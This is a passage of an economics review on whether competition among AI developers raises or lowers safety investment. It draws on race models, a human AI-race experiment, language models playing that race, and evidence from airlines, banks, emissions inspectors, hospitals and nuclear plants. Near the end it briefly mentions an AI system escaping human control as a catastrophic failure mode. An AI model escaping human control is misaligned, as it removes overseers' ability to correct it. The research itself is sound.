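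When the possible harm is very large and the periods matter equally, society does best if nobody releases a system in the first period. In that case, Choi and colleagues would set liability by their rule and reduce both the advantage of being first and the similarity between systems. They suggest public support for open-weight models, and computing power and data for academic researchers. These measures would normally count as lowering barriers to entry, so on this view easier entry could reduce the pressure to release early. But open-weight models fit the argument badly, because their analysis assumes that firms can withdraw a dangerous system.

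The model concerns when firms release a system. Choi and colleagues leave the question of how much firms spend on making it safe to future research. Older economic work on product quality comes closer to addressing that spending.

### Whose opinion of quality counts

*Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (Spence, 1975) explains why a monopolist may choose the wrong quality even when its customers know exactly what they are buying. The price reflects what the product is worth to the customer who only just decides to buy it, but not how much the other customers would value an improvement.

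Suppose an AI service has 50 hospitals and 50 hobbyists as customers. A hospital would pay up to $110 and a hobbyist up to $100. The firm has no costs and charges everyone $100, so it earns $10,000. A safety feature would cost the firm $20 per customer and be worth $50 to each hospital and $5 to each hobbyist. Its total value to customers would be $2,750, which is more than its total cost of $2,000. But the firm could raise its price only to $105 without losing the hobbyists, and its profit would fall to $8,500. If it sold the service with the feature only to the hospitals, at $160, it would earn $7,000. It therefore leaves the feature out.

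The result reverses if the customers who are hardest to win care most about safety. A bank that will not use AI until it is more reliable might be such a customer, and a monopolist trying to win the bank's business could provide more safety than its existing customers would choose to pay for. The firm could also sell a safer version to hospitals at a higher price. This is easier when the added safety comes from a feature such as human review than when it comes from the underlying model, which all customers share.

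A regulator would face the same difficulty, because it would need to know what quality is worth to the average customer. Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation, which limits a firm's profit to a percentage of its invested capital, might have advantages here. That rule gives a firm a reason to buy more capital, so it might favour safety work that needs data centres, but it would do little for safety work that consists of waiting.

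### When customers can leave

Safety can help a competitive firm take customers from its rivals. In Tsoy's model, accidents add to a firm's costs, so a firm with a safer product can sell more at a profit. Suppose two firms sell close substitutes and earn $32 million each. With invented values in Tsoy's equations, safety work that cuts one firm's cost per sale by a fifth raises its profit by $25 million and lowers its rival's by $8 million. If the work cost $20 million, the firm would pay for it, but someone who owned both firms might refuse because they would also count the rival's loss.

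Tsoy's provider, which supplies the language model to all these firms, has less reason to invest because it chooses how much safety training to do before it negotiates its fees. If extra training cost $6 million and raised the total profits of the provider and its customers by $10 million, a provider that expected to get half of the gain would not do it. In the main version of the model, there is only one provider, so customers can't switch. A legal minimum would raise safety, but a strict one would also reduce profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

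Customers can punish a company only for the faults they notice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies also have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. More competitors would not solve these problems.

### Managers without pressure

A protected firm can also become careless. If it earns $5 billion a year, its managers might lose $300 million through badly run tests and poor maintenance without putting their jobs at risk. A firm with a profit of $100 million could not survive the same waste. Economists call this managerial slack. It occurs only when owners cannot see what their managers are doing or have little power to replace them.

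Managers who care more about safety than their shareholders do could use slack to pay for longer tests, so slack would not always reduce safety. Competition can also favor careless firms, because a firm that neglects a danger to outsiders may have lower costs than its careful rivals.

### Having something to lose

The best defense of concentration is that secure profits can pay for safety and give a firm a reason to want it. Vipra and Korinek accept that producers in a concentrated market might take more account of safety risks.

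If a firm expects to earn 10 a year indefinitely and discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, those profits are worth 100 today. Suppose skipping some safety work would save it 3 now but carry a 5 percent chance of a disaster that closed the firm. The expected loss is 5, so the firm does the work. If competition reduced its profits to 2 a year, they would be worth only 20, the expected loss would be 1, and the firm would skip the work. Economists have studied this effect mostly in banks.

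The argument holds only if the firm believes a disaster would end its profits. A firm on which many others depend may expect the government to save it. Choi and colleagues point out that finance, health care and other critical sectors increasingly rely on a small number of AI models, so a fault in one could disrupt them all at once. If a single developer supplied most hospitals and banks, a government could hardly let it close after an accident. In the example, a 60 percent chance of rescue would lower the expected loss from 5 to 2, and the firm with secure profits would skip the safety work too.

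The effect of a government rescue on safety depends largely on whom it protects. If the government kept the service running but let the shareholders lose their money and replaced the managers, the people who decide on safety would still have something to lose. The government would also have less need to intervene if customers could switch quickly to another supplier, which is easier in a market with several developers, provided their models do not share the same fault.

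### Cheaper compute and safety

If secure profits can help firms pay for safety, cheaper inputs might too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this possibility for compute. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning a prize, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When compute is cheaper, a firm can buy more of both performance and safety.

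Let X be the compute a firm spends on safety and Y the compute it spends on performance. The odds that the firm avoids a disaster are proportional to:

X^α × Y^(−θβ)

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If a firm doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at four to one, an 80 percent chance of no disaster. Doubling both kinds of spending raises that chance to 83 percent if θ is 0.5, but lowers it to 74 percent if θ is 2.

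When firms are identical, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute increases safety if θ is greater than α/β and otherwise reduces it. A tax on compute would therefore help if capability makes safety much harder to achieve, and would otherwise do harm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race model, by contrast, the effect of extra resources depends on the number of firms.

Nobody has measured θ well. It may be low or even negative where only safe products sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they drove well but crashed often. This market pressure for safety is absent when buyers do not face the dangers themselves.

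Subsidising one firm can raise or lower safety, depending on the size of the subsidy. A very large subsidy can make a disaster almost impossible, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured one can afford to spend heavily on safety. This result supports the case for concentration, but it assumes the prize is worth the same whenever the winner collects it. A firm that wanted powerful AI soon for its own sake would still hurry. A smaller subsidy may reduce safety, because the favoured firm spends more on performance while its rival is still close enough to race.

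It also matters which firm gets a moderate subsidy. In one set of examples, the favoured firm pays half its rival's price for compute, and one firm is better at turning compute into performance. If performance makes safety moderately harder, helping the stronger firm is best, because it widens that firm's lead and relieves the competitive pressure on it. If performance makes safety harder still, it is best to help neither. If performance and safety conflict little and either firm could cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm is better than helping the stronger one.

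Even helping the more careful firm can backfire. Suppose one firm expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival. A subsidy for the careful firm may push the careless one to cut safety to keep up. If the careless firm gets the subsidy instead, it can afford more safety, and the careful firm will not cut its own by as much. Jensen and colleagues find this result for many, but not all, of the values they tried. It is safer to help the careful firm if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster.

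Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them. Their model also assumes that no firms enter or leave the market. Cheaper compute for everyone would probably attract new developers, and a large subsidy for one firm would discourage them, so either policy could change the number of competitors as well as their behaviour.

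## Experiments on safe and unsafe choices under competition

The race models assume that firms work out their best move and make it. An experiment can check whether people behave that way in a race where they are paid for winning. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up online participants and asked each to play a company in a technology race. They preregistered their main hypotheses (recorded them publicly before collecting data), which were that people would choose safe development more often when the risk of a setback was higher, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. The claim in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran in response to those results.

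### The rules of the race

In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so the expected length was nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies got 50 each.

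The winner, or both companies in a tie, then risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With the 60 percent maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. A company that finished behind faced no such risk.

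The table shows a participant's average earnings, in points, if each company makes the same choice throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 60 or 90 percent, two participants do much better if both stay safe. But a participant who expects the rival to be unsafe does better to be unsafe too, even at 90 percent. A participant can also gain from a single unsafe move against a rival that always plays Safe. In a nine-round race, that move is enough to win, and with the 90 percent maximum it raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99 despite carrying a 10 percent risk of a setback.

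### The preregistered results

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent of the time when it was 90 percent. To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers first asked everyone to pick one of six coin-flip gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict unsafe play in the race.

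The researchers added the 10 percent group, whose members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, after seeing how people behaved in the other two. (A caption in the paper reverses the difference, but the averages and regressions both show that unsafe play was most common in this group.) The comparison is weak because the researchers ran the groups at different times and recruited different kinds of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. The difference in unsafe play is no longer statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and the pairing of participants.

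### What predicted an unsafe move

The exploratory regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, all from the second round or later. The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. In the fullest version, if a participant had just played Safe in a roughly level race, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by 1.8, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of playing Unsafe to 65 percent.

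The preregistered regression gives weaker support. It allows each pair its own general tendency to play Unsafe, and the multiplier falls to 1.3 and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Part of the stronger result may therefore reflect differences between pairs, because two people who both liked Unsafe from the start can look as if they were reacting to each other.

The evidence about falling behind depends on interaction terms, which let the effect of one variable vary with another. Here the effect of being ahead varies with what both companies did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients in the fullest regression gives these results:

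| Own last move | Rival's last move | Odds of playing Unsafe, for each step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | × 0.74 |
| Safe | Unsafe | × 0.92 |
| Unsafe | Safe | × 1.19 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | × 1.23 |

After two safe moves, a participant who was a step behind was more likely to play Unsafe than one who was level. After two unsafe moves, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The effect after two safe moves is barely significant when the regression includes each participant's first-round choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). These results are too weak to establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

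The experiment's rules may also explain some of the effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a participant who was behind risked nothing by playing Unsafe unless they caught up. A real developer that is behind can still cause an accident.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that none of these associations proves causation, because each player's moves depend on everything that came before. A cleaner test would pair each participant with a computer that chose Safe or Unsafe at random, so that any difference in participants' responses would have to come from the computer's move.

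### The evolutionary model

To interpret the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modeled a population of players who each use one of four strategies. One strategy always plays Safe and another always plays Unsafe. The other two start with Safe or Unsafe, respectively, and then copy the rival's last move. Players tend to imitate those who earn more, and they occasionally switch strategies at random.

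When imitation is strong, the most common strategy is always playing Unsafe at 10 percent risk, starting unsafe and then copying at 60 percent, and starting safe and then copying at 90 percent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper that shares both authors, reports predicted shares of unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent at these three risk levels. The participants' actual shares were 64, 56 and 56 percent.

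The model comes closer to the data when imitation is very weak. At the best-fitting setting, a player who meets someone earning 50 points more has a 62 percent chance of adopting that person's strategy, compared with 50 percent if the choice were random. The model therefore fits largely because it assumes that people respond only a little to differences in earnings. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing how participants behaved, so the fit is more an interpretation of the data than a test of the model.

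The best strategy at 90 percent depends heavily on the rules of the game. Against a rival that is always unsafe, it plays Safe once and Unsafe from then on. It stays half a step behind, never wins, never risks a setback, and earns 16.6 points on average, compared with 6.8 for a player who is unsafe from the start. An AI company that followed this strategy would develop AI almost as recklessly as the leader.

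### What the design leaves out

Every race had exactly two companies and no newcomer could join, so the experiment cannot show whether a third competitor, or the threat of one, would change how much care the others take. It also had no condition with a single company. The unsafe choice paid more in every round whatever the rival did, so some participants might have chosen it just as often without a rival.

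The experiment also had no safety externality, because a setback cost the winner its own earnings and harmed nobody else. The participants were members of the public, not managers of AI firms, and had no customers, regulators or reputations to think about. They spent about 20 minutes on the task for £2 and a bonus of up to £5.

### Experiments with more contestants

Other researchers have varied the number of competitors, though in games unrelated to AI. Having more competitors should encourage risk-taking. Suppose a careful contestant always scores 50, while a reckless one scores 100 half the time and 0 otherwise. Against one careful rival, either contestant wins half the time. Against nine careful rivals, a careful contestant wins one time in ten, while a reckless one still wins half the time.

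Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared contests of two and eight players. The best performance always won in some contests, while in others a better performance only improved a player's chance of winning, as in a lottery. Players were especially likely to take risks when there were eight of them and the best performance always won. This agrees with Gan's model, in which an extra lab does more damage when a small lead is worth more.

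Competitors can take far more risk than is in their interest. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 percent of participants followed this strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants or when they were not told what the previous winner had done. Winners of such rounds have often gambled and been lucky, so publicity about them can make gambling look wiser than it is.

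*Competition and Risk-Taking* (Gürtler, Struth and Thon, 2022) provides similar evidence from outside the laboratory, using professional biathlon, in which athletes ski and then shoot at targets. Those who ski faster just before shooting miss more often, so speed in that stretch is a measure of risk. Athletes skied faster there when more competitors were close and when the gaps were smaller. This suggests measuring competition in AI by the number of rivals close to the leader, not the number of companies in the market. But the athletes were not randomly assigned to crowded parts of the course, and skiers in a group may go faster partly because they can shelter from the wind behind one another.

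The results support the idea that people take more risks when they have more close rivals. But in all these contests, a failed gamble hurts mainly the person who took it, so the results do not show how people would weigh a danger to the public.

### Effort in patent races

Patent-race experiments measure how much participants spend to get ahead, but participants make no choice about safety. In *Racing with uncertainty*, Zizzo (2001) tested a multi-stage race and found that tied competitors invested more when nearer the end, although this may have reflected a more general link between investment and progress. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least.

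*The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* varied the intensity of competition by changing how much profit two firms could make when their technology was equally good. Fiercer competition, represented by lower profits, led evenly matched firms to spend more on research and firms that were behind to spend less, particularly when the game was short.

These followers seem to give up, while some of the trailing participants in the AI race took bigger risks. Both findings can be true because research costs a follower money it will probably not get back, whereas the unsafe option in the AI race was faster and paid more. A developer that had fallen behind might cut both its research budget and its safety testing.

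### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same two-company race and compared seven of them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, the models' average share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People averaged 56 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came close, at 54 percent, but for different reasons. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it predicted little about what GPT-5.4-nano would do.

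Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. Neither model's share of unsafe moves rose steadily as the number of players grew. GPT-5-nano's went from 16 to 27 to 22 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano's from 84 to 87 to 84 percent. The researchers do not treat these differences as an effect of group size, because they ran only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and because the payoffs changed with the number of players. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 0.33 points a round in a group of three, earns nothing in a group of four, and loses 0.2 points in a group of five.

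It is also unclear whether the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

Telling a model to play an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, instead of the least, raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. An experimenter could therefore get almost any result by choosing the right prompt. Simulations like these are a cheap way to find mistakes in a design before paying people to take part, but they are poor evidence about how companies behave.

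### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test would vary the number of companies and the ease of entry separately. Researchers would randomly assign participants, during the same weeks, to markets of one, two, three or five companies. In half the markets, an outsider could pay a small fee to join after a few rounds. In the other half, the fee would be too high to be worth paying. The single-company markets matter most, because they would show how much care people take when they have no rival and whether the threat of one is enough to change that.

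In each round, every company would divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. An accident would cost the company part of its earnings and would also take money from participants who were not playing. The researchers could vary the loss to these outsiders to see whether it makes people take more care. They would need to run one version with a fixed prize for the whole market and another in which the prize grew with the number of companies. Otherwise they could not tell whether a fall in safety came from having more rivals or from smaller expected winnings.

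Experiments should measure each company's safety spending and the chance that at least one company has an accident, because both can rise at once, as in Gan's model.

Such an experiment is affordable. In the two-company race, participants' shares of unsafe moves had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If the shares varied as much between markets, the experiment would need about 90 markets of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two kinds. Testing four market sizes would take about 990 people, compared with the 471 Fernández Domingos and Han recruited. Testing two entry fees as well would double the 990, not counting potential entrants.

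If safety fell when a second company was added and then stayed level as more joined, having a rival would matter more than the number of rivals. If a lone company cut safety as soon as entry became cheap, barriers to entry would be protecting safety in the game. If it spent little on safety even when nobody could enter, barriers alone would not be enough to protect safety.

The size of any effect found in the laboratory would still be hard to apply to AI firms. Participants can lose no more than a small bonus, whereas firms' choices in the race models depend on the fear of ruin and the hope of an enormous prize. Larger stakes might make people more careful or more eager to win. Running the same game with staff from AI developers would show whether their experience changes their choices, but they would still be risking only a bonus rather than their employer's future.

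## What other industries show about competition and safety

Airlines, banks and power companies have far more at stake in their safety decisions than people playing for a bonus in a laboratory experiment, and governments have sometimes changed how much competition these companies face. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) relied on evidence from such industries because direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It concluded that firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, extra sales cost little and the product becomes much more useful as more people use it (strong network effects).

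### The evidence behind that conclusion

The four works cited for this conclusion give it little support. Two are about whether trade weakens countries' labour or pollution standards, one is about online platforms, and one is about firms that share intellectual property.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tested whether countries treated workers worse after their closest export rivals had begun to do so. Their data cover most of the world's countries over nearly three decades. Labour conditions deteriorated in many countries during that time, but the study found no evidence that export competition was the cause.

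Earlier studies reported a race to the bottom because rival countries' standards tended to move together. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi point out that these studies did not separate declines from improvements. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI. If one developer starts testing its models for longer and a rival copies it, their policies move together without a race to the bottom.

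The 2025 edition also mentions early airlines that cut corners on safety because their profit margins were thin. It cites *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1992), a review article mainly about American airlines after the government stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978. The review's evidence is more reassuring than the example suggests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious about competition, saying only that careful firms may fall behind their rivals. It relies mainly on race models and analyses of incentives, which do not measure safety spending, so the gap that the 2025 edition noted was still open a year later.

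### Airlines after deregulation

In a working paper, Rose (1991) compares American airlines' safety in the ten years before deregulation in 1978 with the ten years after and finds that accidents per million departures fell by 54 percent. The decline closely followed the trend of 1955–77, although rates from 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it. If competition had made airlines careless, accidents should have become more common after deregulation, or at least declined more slowly.

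The causes of accidents do not suggest that airlines neglected maintenance either. Rose reports that Oster and Zorn found that accidents starting with equipment failure fell by 71 percent, more than accidents as a whole. Kennet examined the histories of 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between workshop visits after deregulation, but their engines were no more likely to shut down. The airlines may have learned which maintenance was unnecessary. A company that spends less on safety is therefore not always less safe.

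The evidence on airline deregulation compares one country before and after a single reform. Aircraft were improving throughout, and nobody knows how quickly accidents would have declined without deregulation.

The new airlines had a worse safety record. Barnett and Higgins calculated that from 1979 to 1986, passengers on established jet airlines faced a one in 11.8 million risk of death per flight. On 19 new jet airlines, the risk was one in 870,000, nearly 14 times as high. But the second figure depends on only three fatal crashes, so one more or fewer would have changed it a lot.

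Competition might also affect safety by reducing profits. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 5 percentage points higher, its accident rate the following year was about 5 percent lower and its fatal accident rate more than 15 percent lower. The link was strongest for small and mid-sized airlines, possibly because regulators watch the largest airlines more closely and those airlines can borrow more easily in a bad year. Among the largest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents (dangerous events that caused no serious damage or injury).

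Profit is only a rough measure of competition, since expensive fuel or a recession can also reduce it. Rose therefore says that the result is not an argument for or against deregulation. Later research also suggests that the link between profit and safety is less simple. Brigham Young University describes a study by Madsen of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their recent level. An airline just short of its target may have the strongest reason to economise.

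Deregulation also lowered fares, which persuaded some people to fly instead of drive. Driving is much more dangerous, and one estimate is that the switch saved about 1,700 lives a year. Rose thinks this estimate is implausibly large, but notes that even a fifth of it would exceed the number of passengers killed on American airlines in any of the previous ten years. Cheaper AI could likewise save lives if it replaced something more dangerous, or cause deaths if people started using it for tasks they had previously done more safely.

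### Banks

Banks provide the best-known test of whether secure profits make firms careful. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, studied large American banking groups in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were allowing more competition. He measured market power by the ratio of a bank's market value to its book value. Banks with a higher ratio held more capital to absorb losses and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors considered them safer. But a high ratio can also reflect good management, which can make a bank both valuable and safe however many rivals it has.

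*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and De Nicoló, 2005) gave a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. A bank with little competition charges its borrowers higher interest, which can push them into riskier projects. Suppose a company borrows $100 and can choose between a project that returns $120 for certain and one with an 80% chance of returning $123 and a 20% chance of returning nothing. If the risky project fails, the company repays nothing. If the company owes $105, it earns $15 from the safe project and $14.40 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the safe project. If it owes $112, it earns $8 from the safe project and $8.80 on average from the risky one, so it chooses the risky project.

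The theory does not show which effect is larger. *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) tested this using differences in when American states admitted banks from other states. Banks close to a newly opened border faced more new competition than distant ones, which allowed comparisons between banks in the same state. The study found that more competition made banks riskier, partly by reducing their profits. Its design is much stronger than Keeley's, but the banks all had deposit insurance, so most customers had little reason to care about the risk.

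*Competition and Bank Opacity* (2016), by the same three economists, found that competition made banks' accounts more reliable. Banks manipulated their provisions for bad loans less and corrected their published accounts less often. More competition can therefore lead firms to take more risks while disclosing more about them.

### Inspectors and rating agencies

Some customers pay for a safety check they would prefer to be lenient. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions, and the state limits the price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Garages choose their locations, so unrecorded differences between neighbourhoods could explain part of this pattern.

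Credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings and want high ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew rapidly. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, compared industries by how much market share Fitch had gained. Where Fitch had gained more, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings predicted defaults less well.

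Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed this result. They argued that Fitch had grown most in industries that would have received higher ratings anyway, and found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after accounting for differences between industries. The emissions study is therefore better evidence that competition can corrupt inspectors.

### Hospitals and nuclear plants

Competition seems to have improved English hospitals after 2006, when patients gained more choice and the government paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals that had many rivals nearby with hospitals that had few, before and after the reform. Where hospitals had more rivals, patients became less likely to die and had shorter stays, and treatment cost no more. However, hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities and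 might have improved for other reasons.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients and earns £1,000 on each. Better care would cost another £200 per patient. If it attracted 300 patients from other hospitals, total earnings would rise from £1 million to £1.04 million. If the hospital had few rivals and gained only 50 patients, total earnings would fall to £840,000.

Competition had worked differently in the 1990s, when English hospitals competed on price as well as quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that competition shortened waiting times but increased deaths after heart attacks. The health authorities that bought the treatment could easily compare waiting times but had little information about death rates, so hospitals shortened waits by sacrificing quality that the buyers could not see.

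American nuclear plants have also faced competition, and their accidents pose a much larger danger to outsiders. When some states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, but the new owners had to sell power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at reactors that utilities kept. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and by some measures it improved. The reactors that were sold also produced more electricity.

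A likely reason is that an unsafe reactor loses money when it has to shut down. At $50 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in revenue for each day it is shut down. A utility with regulated prices might recover part of that from its customers, but an independent owner cannot. The study's main weakness is that Hausman had to judge the risk of a meltdown from smaller events, such as unplanned shutdowns and fires, because no reactor melted down.

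### Why the results differ

The table compares the cases on five conditions that could explain their results.

| Industry | Can buyers see safety? | Do buyers want it? | Who else may suffer? | Prices | Can an inspector stop operations? | Result of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines after 1978 | Partly | Yes | Few outsiders | Free | Yes | No clear decline in safety |
| US banks | Partly | Little, if insured | Deposit insurer, taxpayers | Mostly free | Yes | More risk |
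| New York emissions tests | Yes, as pass or fail | No | People who breathe the air | Capped | Yes, if it detects cheating | More lenient tests |
| Credit ratings | Partly | No, if they issue bonds | Investors | Free | Hardly | Worse ratings, though disputed |
| English hospitals, 1990s | Hardly | Yes | Few outsiders | Negotiated | Hardly | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Partly | Yes | Few outsiders | Fixed | Hardly | Fewer deaths |
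| US nuclear plants | Hardly | Little | Neighbours | Free | Yes | No decline, some improvement |

With seven cases and five conditions, the table cannot prove which condition matters most, but some comparisons are informative. The government limited prices for both emissions tests and hospital treatment after 2006, but the results were opposite. When firms cannot compete on price, they compete on whatever else their customers want, which was survival for patients and a passing result for motorists.

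Inspectors can close both banks and nuclear plants, and a failure at either may harm outsiders. The two industries may differ in how soon carelessness reduces the owner's profits. A reactor in poor condition stops often and loses revenue at once, and American regulators keep inspectors at every plant. A bank that makes risky loans reports higher profits for years before the losses appear, and its owners may expect a government rescue. According to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, the evidence that such protection makes firms take more risks is mixed.

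### What the conditions imply for AI

More competition should help with the faults that customers notice in an AI system, such as computer code that does not work. In this respect, AI resembles the hospitals after 2006. It resembles the hospitals of the 1990s for less visible faults. If nobody publishes comparable results for safety, a developer has a reason to move staff from safety tests to capability research when this would raise its published benchmark scores.

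Published figures would help customers only if developers measured risk in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, rarely set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The frameworks also differ in how they define danger thresholds, so a buyer can't easily tell which developer is more careful.

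Customers do not always want safety, even when they can see it. A hospital wants accurate medical advice, but a user whose request was refused may want a more permissive model and can switch to one in a minute. Competition corrects the refusal if it was a mistake, but if it prevented a cyberattack, the user is like a motorist looking for a garage with lenient inspections, and more competitors make a permissive model easier to find.

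AI auditors could face the same pressure. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own outside auditor. An auditor that delays a release by three months may lose the client to a more lenient one, and competition among auditors would make that more likely. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could choose each developer's auditor.

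The safety externality is clearest in New York's emissions tests, where garages lost nothing when they passed a dirty car and other people breathed its fumes. Similarly, if an AI model helped a criminal attack a company that was not the developer's customer, that company would bear the harm. More competition among developers would do little to protect it and could increase the danger.

AI developers set their own prices, so a price war could push them to spend less on work that customers cannot see. A legal minimum price would leave more money for safety, but the emissions tests show that firms may respond by competing in other ways. A developer that could not cut its price might offer faster releases or fewer refusals instead.

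An inspector with the power to stop operations protects both customers and outsiders. The nuclear study suggests that competition need not reduce safety where such an inspector exists and a shutdown is expensive. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would lose about $55 million each day a regulator kept its models offline. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted or withdrawn from the market, but it has no inspectors working at AI developers like those at American reactors. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would come closer to the reactor system if the evaluators reported to an authority that could block a release.

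### Where the comparison fails

None of these studies measures the effect of competition on catastrophes, because catastrophes are too rare. Fatal accidents were already rare enough to be a problem for Rose's study, in which each airline averaged only 0.165 a year, or about one every six years. If three AI developers each operated for five years without a catastrophe, that record would still be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual risk of up to 18 percent for each developer.

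Comparing two kinds of market would be even harder. If competition doubled each developer's annual risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, researchers would need more than 20,000 years of operation, added up across developers, in each kind of market to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Researchers can study smaller events instead, as Hausman did with reactors. Rose's data for the 1980s included about 87 reported incidents per million departures, compared with three accidents. But airlines that care about safety may report more of their incidents and so look more dangerous than careless ones. Small events are also a useful guide to large ones only if they have the same causes. An engine failure that ends in a safe landing has much in common with one that ends in a crash, but a chatbot that gives bad legal advice may have little in common with a system that escapes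 human control.

Most of these industries also learned from accidents. In aviation, investigators examined wreckage, and manufacturers and regulators then changed aircraft designs and rules for every airline. A new airline could buy aircraft that already incorporated those lessons, whereas a new frontier AI developer builds a system whose dangers nobody fully understands. If the first serious failure were irreversible, developers would have no chance to apply its lessons to later models.

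The firms in these studies mostly competed for customers, not to be first to a new technology. Science is a closer parallel, because the researchers who publish a discovery first get most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein studied biologists who work out the structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database with objective measures of quality. The most promising structures attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster and less accurately. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. The study shows that races can reduce care. It doesn't show how much care people would take if a mistake could be fatal, because other scientists can correct a poor protein structure later.

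## Safety effort at AI firms, as far as it can be observed

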